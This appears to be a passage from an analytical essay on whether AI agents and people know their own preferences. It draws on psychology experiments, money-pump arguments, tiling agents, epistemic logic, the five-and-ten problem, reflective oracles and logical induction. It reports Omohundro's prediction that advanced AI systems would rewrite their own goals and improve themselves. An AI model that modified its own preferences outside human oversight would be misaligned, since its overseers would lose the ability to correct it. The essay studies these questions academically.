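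Stored facts alone would not easily explain Plunkett and colleagues' results, because their training in self-report carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled. The two findings may be compatible if the model applies a weight on noise, for example, every time it compares two flats. The weight would then be present within a single pass, unlike a rate. Nobody has tested this directly. Blandfort and Pawar suggest looking inside an open model for a representation of its own rates.

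### People who explain and predict themselves

Psychologists used the same kind of control on people much earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

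To find out where people's explanations came from, Nisbett and Bellows compared participants' reports with observers' guesses. Participants read a long application for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor, judged the applicant, and reported how each of five details had affected their judgement. The researchers varied these details, which included whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk. The observers guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement without seeing the application.

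| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses, whether or not the reports were correct. The reports about intelligence were very accurate, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared ideas about what influences people. They propose counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

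Nisbett and Wilson describe a version of the generic question for people. To check whether a stockbroker knows how they weigh a company's growth against its earnings, a researcher should also ask them how the stockbroker next door does it. If that answer predicts the first stockbroker's decisions as well as the self-report does, the self-report doesn't show special access to their own reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar hold models to nearly the same standard.

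The human evidence has limits too. Each correlation in the job experiment is based on only five details. Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations partly because they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. They accept that people know their own sensations, plans and focus of attention better than observers do, and so can sometimes explain themselves better. Explaining a past judgement is also a different task from forecasting a rate.

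For forecasts, a closer comparison is *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), which examines whether people who expect to behave better than their peers are too cynical about the peers or too generous to themselves. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that 83% of students predicted they would buy a daffodil for charity, while expecting only 56% of their peers to do so, and 43% bought one. In a game where each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said they would cooperate and expected 64% of others to, and 61% did. People's predictions about others were more accurate than their predictions about themselves, which were too generous.

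Dunning describes a later experiment on helping that resembles the models' constant denials even more closely. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help pick up a spilt jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group. They predicted that 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students understood how the situation affects people but did not apply this to themselves. Similarly, models that reported 0% for themselves in every condition gave varied and more informative answers about AI agents in general.

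People and models may mispredict their own behavior for different reasons. Dunning thinks people give too much weight to their own intentions, whereas a model may be repeating descriptions of assistants in its training text. People's forecasts of their own behavior are still informative. In one study of voting, they had a correlation of 0.51 with whether people voted, but forecasts by strangers who knew five facts about a person's interest in the election did almost as well, at 0.48.

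People do seem to judge some things about themselves better than others can. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay from the National Humanities Center, proposes that people are the better judges of their inner traits, such as anxiety and optimism, while others who know them well are better judges of their outward behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Others can observe what someone tends to choose, so on this account, even a person's preferences could be judged at least as well by someone who had watched them choose for long enough.

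## What ideal reflective agents are assumed to know about themselves

People who misjudge what they would choose can usually go on choosing as before. The same mistake is more serious for an agent that relies on its beliefs about its preferences to decide how to rewrite those preferences. Some theories of advanced AI predict that an agent with conflicting preferences would rewrite them this way until they were coherent.

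Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gives an influential version of this prediction. He argues that, unless designers prevent it, an advanced goal-seeking system will tend to model its own operation, improve itself and represent its goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his talk on the paper, he describes a system that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it liked better. Competitors can exploit only the weaknesses they find, but a system that could examine its own structure would look for all such weaknesses and remove them, if this did not take too many resources.

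In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) takes the opposite view of what such systems would want. Salib also notes that words like "want" can be metaphorical here, because a capable agent will act as if it had the relevant goals.

### What the agent has to do

To make its preferences coherent, an agent has to represent them, notice that some conflict, choose a revision and foresee how it will behave afterwards. Even representing them may be hard. As Omohundro notes, designers can leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, and the system would then have to work out what they are.

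An agent can easily miss a conflict if it looks at its preferences one at a time. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each case. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Each preference makes sense on its own, and the agent can see the cycle only by considering all three together. The agent also has to know what it cares about, or it may see conflicts that aren't there. For example, a person who prefers coffee in the morning and tea at night has consistent preferences.

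Any revision that removes a cycle from an agent's preferences overrules at least one current preference, so the agent needs to know how much each one matters to it. Omohundro adds that an irrational whole often results from conflict between rational parts. An agent whose cycle arose this way might have to know about the parts to decide which to overrule.

Finally, the agent has to foresee the effects of the change. A small mistake could give it goals that make it act against its present ones for the rest of its existence, so Omohundro expects systems to study themselves carefully before they change anything. He does not assume that they know themselves from the start, but his conclusion that they will become coherent and still pursue their original goals depends on this study succeeding.

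### A coherent report of incoherent choices

Suppose an agent picks B when offered A or B, C when offered B or C, and A when offered A or C. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A. The agent then has A again and $3 less. Philosophers call an agent in this position a money pump.

When someone asks the agent for its preferences, it reports the ranking A, B, C.

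| Options | What the agent picks | What it would pick under its reported ranking A, B, C | What it would pick under the ranking C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A | B |
| B or C | C | B | C |
| A or C | A | A | C |

Because the report contains no conflict, an agent that checked only its report would conclude that it had nothing to fix and would keep paying the trader. If it noticed the mismatch and trained itself to match its choices to the report, the cycle would disappear, but the agent would have reversed two of its three choices when reversing any one would have been enough. For example, if it reversed only its choice of A over C, its choices would fit the ranking C, B, A.

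The damage could be greater if some preferences are stronger than others. Suppose the agent picks B over A 90% of the time, C over B 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the ranking C, B, A agrees with 70% of its choices:

(90 + 80 + 40) / 3 = 70.

The reported ranking agrees with 30% of the agent's choices. If the agent trusted its report, it would adopt the exact reverse of the ranking that best fits its choices.

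Changing two choices is not always a mistake. A smoker who says that health matters more than cigarettes may want to act on that, however many choices it overturns. The statement is then a goal rather than a description of the smoker's current choices. An agent that revises itself has to know whether its report is a goal or a description. The same doubt applies to the medical models' statements of what the weight of a missed illness "should be".

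The accuracy of a self-report also depends on the form of the question. No ranking of three options can match more than two of this agent's three pairwise choices, so even with perfect self-knowledge, the agent would give a partly wrong answer if it had to rank them. If asked about each pair separately, it could report the cycle.

### Foreseeing one's own choices

The agent loses $3 because it treats each swap as if it were the only one, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A sophisticated chooser instead uses backward induction, which means predicting what it would choose at the end of a sequence and reasoning back from there. If the agent knew about all three swaps, it would foresee that once it had C it would pay to get A back. So when the trader offered to swap B for C, the agent would be choosing between keeping B and returning to A with less money. It would keep B, having paid $1 for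 a swap it wanted.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers, in which foresight doesn't protect the agent. In a version for this agent, which starts with A, the series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The trader first offers to go away for $1, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for C, and if it refuses again, to swap A for B. An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A for free.

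A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the last offer. It prefers B to A, so it would accept B. The middle offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and it would accept C. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with C. It prefers A to C, so it pays $1 to keep A, which it already had.

This argument works only if the agent predicts itself correctly. Suppose it predicts its later choices from its reported ranking, but still makes each choice according to its real preferences. It believes that A is its favourite, so it expects to refuse both swaps and sees no reason to pay. It refuses C, still expecting to keep A, but accepts B when the trader offers it. Because it misreports its preferences, it gets B without paying the dollar that an agent that knows itself would lose.

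The same false belief would harm the agent under the original offers. It would refuse the first swap because it would expect to trade all the way back to A and lose $3, when it would in fact have stopped at B. A mistaken self-prediction can therefore help or harm an incoherent agent.

Gustafsson explicitly assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, keeps the same preferences throughout, and trusts itself to choose rationally as long as it has made no irrational choice. He does not list the agent's knowledge of its own preferences as a separate condition, but his argument relies on it, because it goes directly from the fact that the agent prefers B to the agent's prediction that it will choose B.

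Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, likewise avoid assuming that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Their argument targets agents who treat known and unknown odds differently. It requires an agent to believe less about its future rationality, which is a separate matter from whether it knows its preferences.

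A money pump also doesn't show which preference an agent should give up, or that the agent would give up any. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape the pump, this confirms that the original ones were irrational. But he also points out that changing them can have drawbacks. If the drawbacks are serious enough, an agent that judges by its current preferences will keep its cyclic preferences.

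### Trusting a future self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that would approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals. They call this "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next. A powerful agent can't work out all its decisions in advance, so they don't assume that an agent knows all its future choices. They do require that it be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do, and for that it must know enough about how the successor makes decisions. The straightforward way of formalising this runs into a logical obstacle.

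Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid that obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. They also state what the agent knows about itself, in an assumption they call "Knowledge of Decision Procedure":

p(π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a)) = 1.

Here π\*(o) is the action the agent takes when it observes o, and u is its utility. The formula means that the agent is certain it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, although it need not know which action that is.

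Demski and colleagues assume that if such an agent alters itself today to force a particular action tomorrow, this is worth exactly as much as leaving itself alone and taking the same action anyway. The agent also expects that whatever its decision rule picks tomorrow will be at least as good as any action it could force, so it has nothing to gain by altering itself. The proof needs further assumptions, including that each alteration affects only one action in one situation.

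Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires a lot of self-knowledge. The agent must be able to reason about its own expectations, and it must know, or overestimate, how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The assumption that an agent maximises its utility can't be true of an agent with cyclic preferences, because no utility function represents those preferences. If such an agent were certain that it maximised its utility, it would be wrong about itself. The proof therefore applies to an agent that is already coherent and has no reason to change, and doesn't show how an incoherent agent could become coherent.

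Demski and colleagues also give an example in which an agent's expectations about itself affect what it does. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is green with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so green is better only if q is above 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red both times, which makes its prediction accurate but earns it $5 instead of $10.

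### Self-knowledge as an axiom

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, states assumptions about self-knowledge more openly than theories of choice do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the modern subject began with G. H. von Wright's work in 1951, which Jaakko Hintikka extended in his book *Knowledge and Belief*. If Kp means that an agent knows p, the two introspection axioms are

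Kp → KKp (positive introspection) and

¬Kp → K¬Kp (negative introspection).

An agent that satisfies both axioms knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. The axioms describe an ideal but don't explain how an agent could have such knowledge. A set of teaching notes, also called *Epistemic Logic*, introduces negative introspection as suitable for an ideal knower.

Positive introspection is also contentious. It would make knowledge "luminous", which roughly means that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* notes powerful arguments that other mental states are not luminous.

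Both axioms concern knowledge, so applying them to preferences requires the further assumption that an agent knows whether it prefers B to A. The agent with the cycle fails this condition because it prefers B to A but reports the opposite.

### Whether a rational agent can be blind to its own attitudes

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argues that self-knowledge comes with rationality. He considers a "self-blind" creature, which has normal intelligence and understands what beliefs and desires are, but can learn about its own beliefs and desires only as an outsider would. MIT's *Shoemaker, Lecture II* (2015) presents a version of the argument with two premises. The first is that a rational creature revises its attitudes in response to experience in ways that make them more consistent. The second is that removing inconsistencies rationally requires knowing what one's attitudes are. It follows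 that a self-blind creature could not be rational.

One objection is that the revision could happen without the creature knowing about it. Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection both tend to remove irrational behaviour, and neither process requires a firm or an animal to know its own preferences. Developers could likewise train a preference cycle out of a model that had never represented it.

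Shoemaker's defenders can reply that some ways of resolving an inconsistency are deliberate. A scientist who runs another experiment because two of their beliefs conflict seems to need some awareness of the conflict. This is a good reply for agents that deliberately rewrite their preferences, but it shows only that they need self-knowledge, not that they have it. Shoemaker's argument also starts from a rational creature, and an agent whose preferences conflict is not ideally rational, so it might not know its own attitudes even if an ideal agent must.

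Shoemaker's other argument imagines George, who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else but can learn his own attitudes only as an outside observer would. Shoemaker argues that nothing in George's behaviour would reveal this, so it would be absurd to call him self-blind. MIT's seminar notes object that George might instead show how much ordinary self-knowledge a person could have without any privileged method. If that is right, George could find and remove a cycle in his preferences by studying his own choices, even if he predicted them no better than an observer with the same evidence.

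In a later paper, Shoemaker holds that when a rational person with the right concepts believes something, they thereby also believe that they believe it. He denies that anyone can falsely believe that they have a belief, and treats apparent examples as cases of contradictory beliefs. If the same held for preferences, the agent in the example would prefer A to B and also B to A. To predict its choices, someone would still need to know which preference determined them.

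Other philosophers dispute the general link between rationality and self-knowledge. Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends empiricism, the view that people's knowledge of their own attitudes rests on empirical justification. On that view, one has to investigate whether a particular agent knows its preferences rather than infer it from the agent's rationality.

### Five things to test separately

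Transparent self-access combines several abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

| Part | What researchers can test | What can happen to the agent with the cycle if it lacks this |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether its reports match its choices | It finds no cycle, or reverses the wrong choices |
| Advantage over outsiders | Whether it predicts itself better than an outsider with the same information | It has to study its choices as an outsider would |
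| Grounding | Whether the process that produces its choices also produces its reports | It revises a description that has no effect on its choices |
| Breadth across situations | Whether its reports hold for different prompts, stakes and settings | It removes the cycle in one situation and keeps it in another |
| Keeping up with change | Whether its reports change when its preferences do | It tries to correct a preference that it has already changed |

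The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes infallibility, which means never wrongly believing that one is in a mental state, from omniscience, which means always knowing which states one is in. In its example, Kate trusts her mother but believes a therapist who tells her that she doesn't. She is not infallible, because she wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother, and she is not omniscient, because she doesn't know that she trusts her. Few philosophers, if any, now think that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states. Models can also fall well short of this. GPT-4o, for example, reports its instilled preferences with moderate accuracy.

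None of these theories of choice requires the agent to know its preferences better than outsiders do. A system that learned its preferences by reading its own code could revise them even if an engineer with the same code knew them just as well. Knowing them better would still save the agent work and make it harder for a trader to predict. Llama 70B had this kind of advantage over GPT-4o in the 2024 experiment, but only for single answers.

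Grounding is easy to confuse with what philosophers call transparency, the view that a person finds out whether they believe there will be a war by thinking about whether there will be one, not by looking inward. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that this may create a new belief instead of revealing one the person already had. Similarly, an agent asked whether it prefers A or B might compare them on the spot and report the result. If a preference is a disposition to rank options in a certain way when comparing them, as Gustafsson holds, the comparison would reveal it. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the comparison reveals it only when the agent's choices depend on the same comparison. Atkinson and colleagues found signs of such a shared process in their largest Qwen3 model.

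The agent needs to know its preferences across a range of situations because a cycle can appear in some and not others. The agent might choose consistently when it gives advice but pay the trader when it handles money. If it learned about its preferences only from giving advice, its report could be accurate for advice and still miss the cycle. This kind of knowledge seems especially hard for language models, since those that Blandfort and Pawar tested were poor at predicting how their behaviour varied between conditions.

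An agent's self-knowledge can also become outdated while it revises itself, as GPT-4o's partly did after further training. Suppose the agent with the cycle correctly decides to reverse its choice between A and C. It now picks C over A, so its choices fit the ranking C, B, A. If its self-description still includes the old preference for A over C, it may reverse that choice a second time. This would restore the cycle, and the trader could charge it again.

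## Limits on self-prediction that hold even for ideal agents

The agent that restored its own cycle had an outdated description of itself, which it could have corrected by checking. Other gaps in self-knowledge would remain no matter how carefully an agent studied itself. Because of these gaps, no agent can have full, transparent access to itself, although theorists have found ways to preserve much of that access.

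### An agent that defies predictions

Some choices are impossible to predict correctly if the chooser sees the prediction first. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) considers a predictor that must write down whether an agent will choose 0 or 1.

1. The prediction is correct only if P = A.
2. The agent sees P before it chooses.
3. The agent always does the opposite of what it sees, so A = not-P.
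4. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

No predictor can correctly announce the choice of an agent that reads the prediction, 0 or 1, and then chooses the other number. The proof is a diagonal argument, which shows that a general method fails by applying it to a case built to contradict it. More knowledge or computing power would not help the predictor. If it writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, everyone, including the predictor, knows that the agent will choose 1. But writing 1 instead would make the agent choose 0. The agent doesn't need free will, since a simple computer program can reverse its input.

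The agent can also be its own predictor. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines a machine that predicts a rebellious man called Bob with 99% accuracy, provided that he doesn't see its predictions. Bob could also be good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he finally predicted. These traits seem to conflict, but the essay suggests they could coexist if Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, and so never manages to defy it. But the prediction would then come after he had made his choice, too late to help him plan.

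In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) replies that the argument shows only the obvious point that nobody can predict an event while acting to disprove the prediction. The limit is narrow because it depends on how the agent responds to hearing the prediction.

| The agent's response to a prediction | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|
| Chooses 0 whatever it hears | 0 |
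| Chooses 1 whatever it hears | 1 |
| Does what it hears | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | None |

A prediction is a fixed point if it stays true after the agent hears it, like the self-reported rate that remains accurate after a model trains on it. Only the last agent has no fixed point. The third has two, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a predictor could control such an agent by choosing which prediction to share.

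The argument concerns choices, not preferences. The last agent can truthfully report that it prefers to defy predictions, and even that it would choose 1 if told the prediction is 0, and 0 if told it is 1. But it can't consult a correct forecast of its choice before choosing.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that wants to choose well can also fail to do so because it reasons about itself. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the rules of the situation. It is programmed to search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

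If the agent searches long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems that it should find no such proof. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. By this theorem, a system that can prove □P → P can also prove P, where □P means "P is provable". Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

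1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove □P → P.
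6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The conditional the agent proved is true, but only because the agent won't take the $10. Its mistake is to use that conditional to predict what would happen if it did take the $10. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid.

This problem with choices can also mislead someone trying to measure preferences. An observer who relied on revealed preference would wrongly infer from the agent's choice that it prefers $5 to $10, even though the agent could correctly report that it prefers more money. An agent could face the same difficulty when deciding whether to revise a preference, if it tried to prove what would follow from keeping the preference and from changing it.

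Demski and Garrabrant consider several fixes, including an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it proves about the two options. This agent would take the $10 here, but misleading proofs can be short too, and in a more complicated world it may find one first. Adding uncertainty often doesn't help either. Suppose an agent is nearly sure that it will take the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it assumes it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

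A more promising repair makes the agent try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. Under one such rule, an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. This makes an ordinary agent behave a little like the defiant agent, so it gives up some knowledge of its own choices but gains experience of both options. That experience can still mislead it. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire an agent whose policy is to steal, so the agent could wrongly learn from the random theft that stealing is worthwhile.

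A LessWrong proposal, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, also handles the five-and-ten problem. A commenter objects that the proposal amounts to intervening on the agent's action from outside, and so might not work for related problems. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how hard it is to formalise how an agent that knows its own choice should think about the alternatives. They do not expect intelligent machines to lose money this way.

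### Oracles that randomise

An agent can keep accurate knowledge of its own choices if it accepts probabilities in place of definite answers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1 has a probability greater than p of outputting 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle obeying these rules for every such question exists.

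A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 50%, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make 1 − r equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − r were below 50%, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make 1 − r equal to 1, also a contradiction. So r must be 50%, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this holds for every reflective oracle. The program can therefore know the exact probability of each output, but not which one it will produce.

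Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent can use the oracle to choose well. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The agent is certain to pick an action with the highest expected utility exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on this question. In the five-and-ten problem, if taking the $10 is action 1 and has utility 1, and taking the $5 has utility 0.5, the probability is 0.75 and the agent takes the $10. It avoids the misleading proof because Fallenstein and colleagues supply a model of what each action would cause, so the agent doesn't have to derive this from its own code.

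They also supply the agent's utility function as a table, so their results concern its choices and take its preferences as given. They do not show how an agent could discover what it prefers or repair a cycle in its preferences.

Researchers still use reflective oracles to study self-prediction. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions from its beliefs about which strategy it is following, rather than planning them, and chooses its current action accordingly. The 2023 work assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies for which this is true, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does so with both reflective oracles and a variant of them. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), Kusum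 builds an ideal predictor that can consider hypotheses that depend on its own forecasts.

These agents remain idealisations. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but can't determine how close the approximation is at any point. Agents that predict each other must also all use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Assuming a shared oracle is more reasonable for a single agent that uses it to predict both itself and its surroundings.

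### Approximate knowledge of one's own beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) examines an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs rather than its choices. The paper describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them each day. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while taking limited risk.

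Their introspection theorem covers any sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can write down efficiently. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n, and choose a range from a to b. The theorem guarantees that

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.

If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range by more than δₙ, the inductor gives the quoted statement a probability below εₙ. Both δₙ and εₙ shrink towards zero, so an inductor that gives a statement a probability of 75% will, late enough in the sequence, be almost certain that its probability is between 70% and 80%. This approximate version of the introspection axioms doesn't guarantee that the inductor estimates its own probabilities accurately on any particular day.

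The inductor can also handle statements designed to defeat it, such as "on day n, the probability of this statement will be below 80%". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying; if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. The inductor's probabilities for such statements converge on 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it. This works because traders must adjust their purchases smoothly as the price changes. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there might be no stable price.

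Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on an inductor later giving a statement a probability above 95%, it already gives that statement a probability of at least about 95%. The exact theorem blurs the 95% cut-off because a sharp one would fail for self-referring statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the inductor as having limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

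All these results concern beliefs, so an agent could trust its future beliefs in this sense and still have no assurance that its future self would want the same things. An inductor could try to predict a preference ranking as it would the output of any other program, but the introspection theorem does not cover the ranking. Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, is far too slow for practical use, and may take an extremely long time to reach the guaranteed accuracy.

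### States their owner may not recognise

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that hardly any mental state is luminous. A state is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. In his example, someone feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that they can't notice any change from one moment to the next. They consider whether they feel cold all through the morning, and by noon they feel hot.

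1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous, so that whenever they feel cold, they know it.
2. Knowledge needs a margin for error. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold at the next. Otherwise they would be almost as confident a moment later and wrong, so their earlier belief would be too unreliable to count as knowledge.
3. They feel cold at dawn, so they know it, so they feel cold a moment later, and so on until noon.
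4. But at noon they feel hot, so if the second premise is right, feeling cold is not luminous.

The argument extends to preferences. Suppose further training slowly weakens an agent's preference for A over B until it prefers B. Just before the switch, the agent would still prefer A without being in a position to know it. The argument allows the agent to know its preference when it is far from the switch, so the gap in its self-knowledge may be small. But for an agent that revises itself gradually, the gap would come in the middle of a revision.

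Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that the argument works only if a person's beliefs about a state can diverge radically from the state itself, even after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks mental states are luminous would deny this, and might hold, for example, that feeling cold partly consists in being ready to judge that one feels cold. Philosophers still disagree about the second premise, which *Are we luminous?* defends. *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument but offers a separate counterexample to positive introspection.

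Berker's reply is more convincing for feelings than for dispositions to choose, because an agent can judge that it prefers one option but choose another.

### Why language models' errors have other causes

The diagonal argument applies only if the chooser sees the prediction. In the self-prediction experiments, a model makes its report in one context and its choice in another, so it doesn't see the prediction when it chooses. Under these conditions, even a model that acted against every prediction it saw could report its choices correctly, just as the machine could predict Bob when he didn't see its forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar could also predict much of the misreported behaviour from how other models behaved.

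The other limits don't explain these errors either. The models were not searching for proofs about their own source code. Williamson's argument implies ignorance close to a boundary, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, and it sometimes did. Reflective oracles and logical inductors show what ideal reasoners could achieve, not that a real model must fail.

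If researchers did let a model see its prediction before choosing, the prediction might well become more accurate, because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers. They would often behave like the agent in the table that does what it hears. These limits affect an agent more if it consults its self-predictions while deciding how to revise its preferences, because its predictions then help determine what it does.
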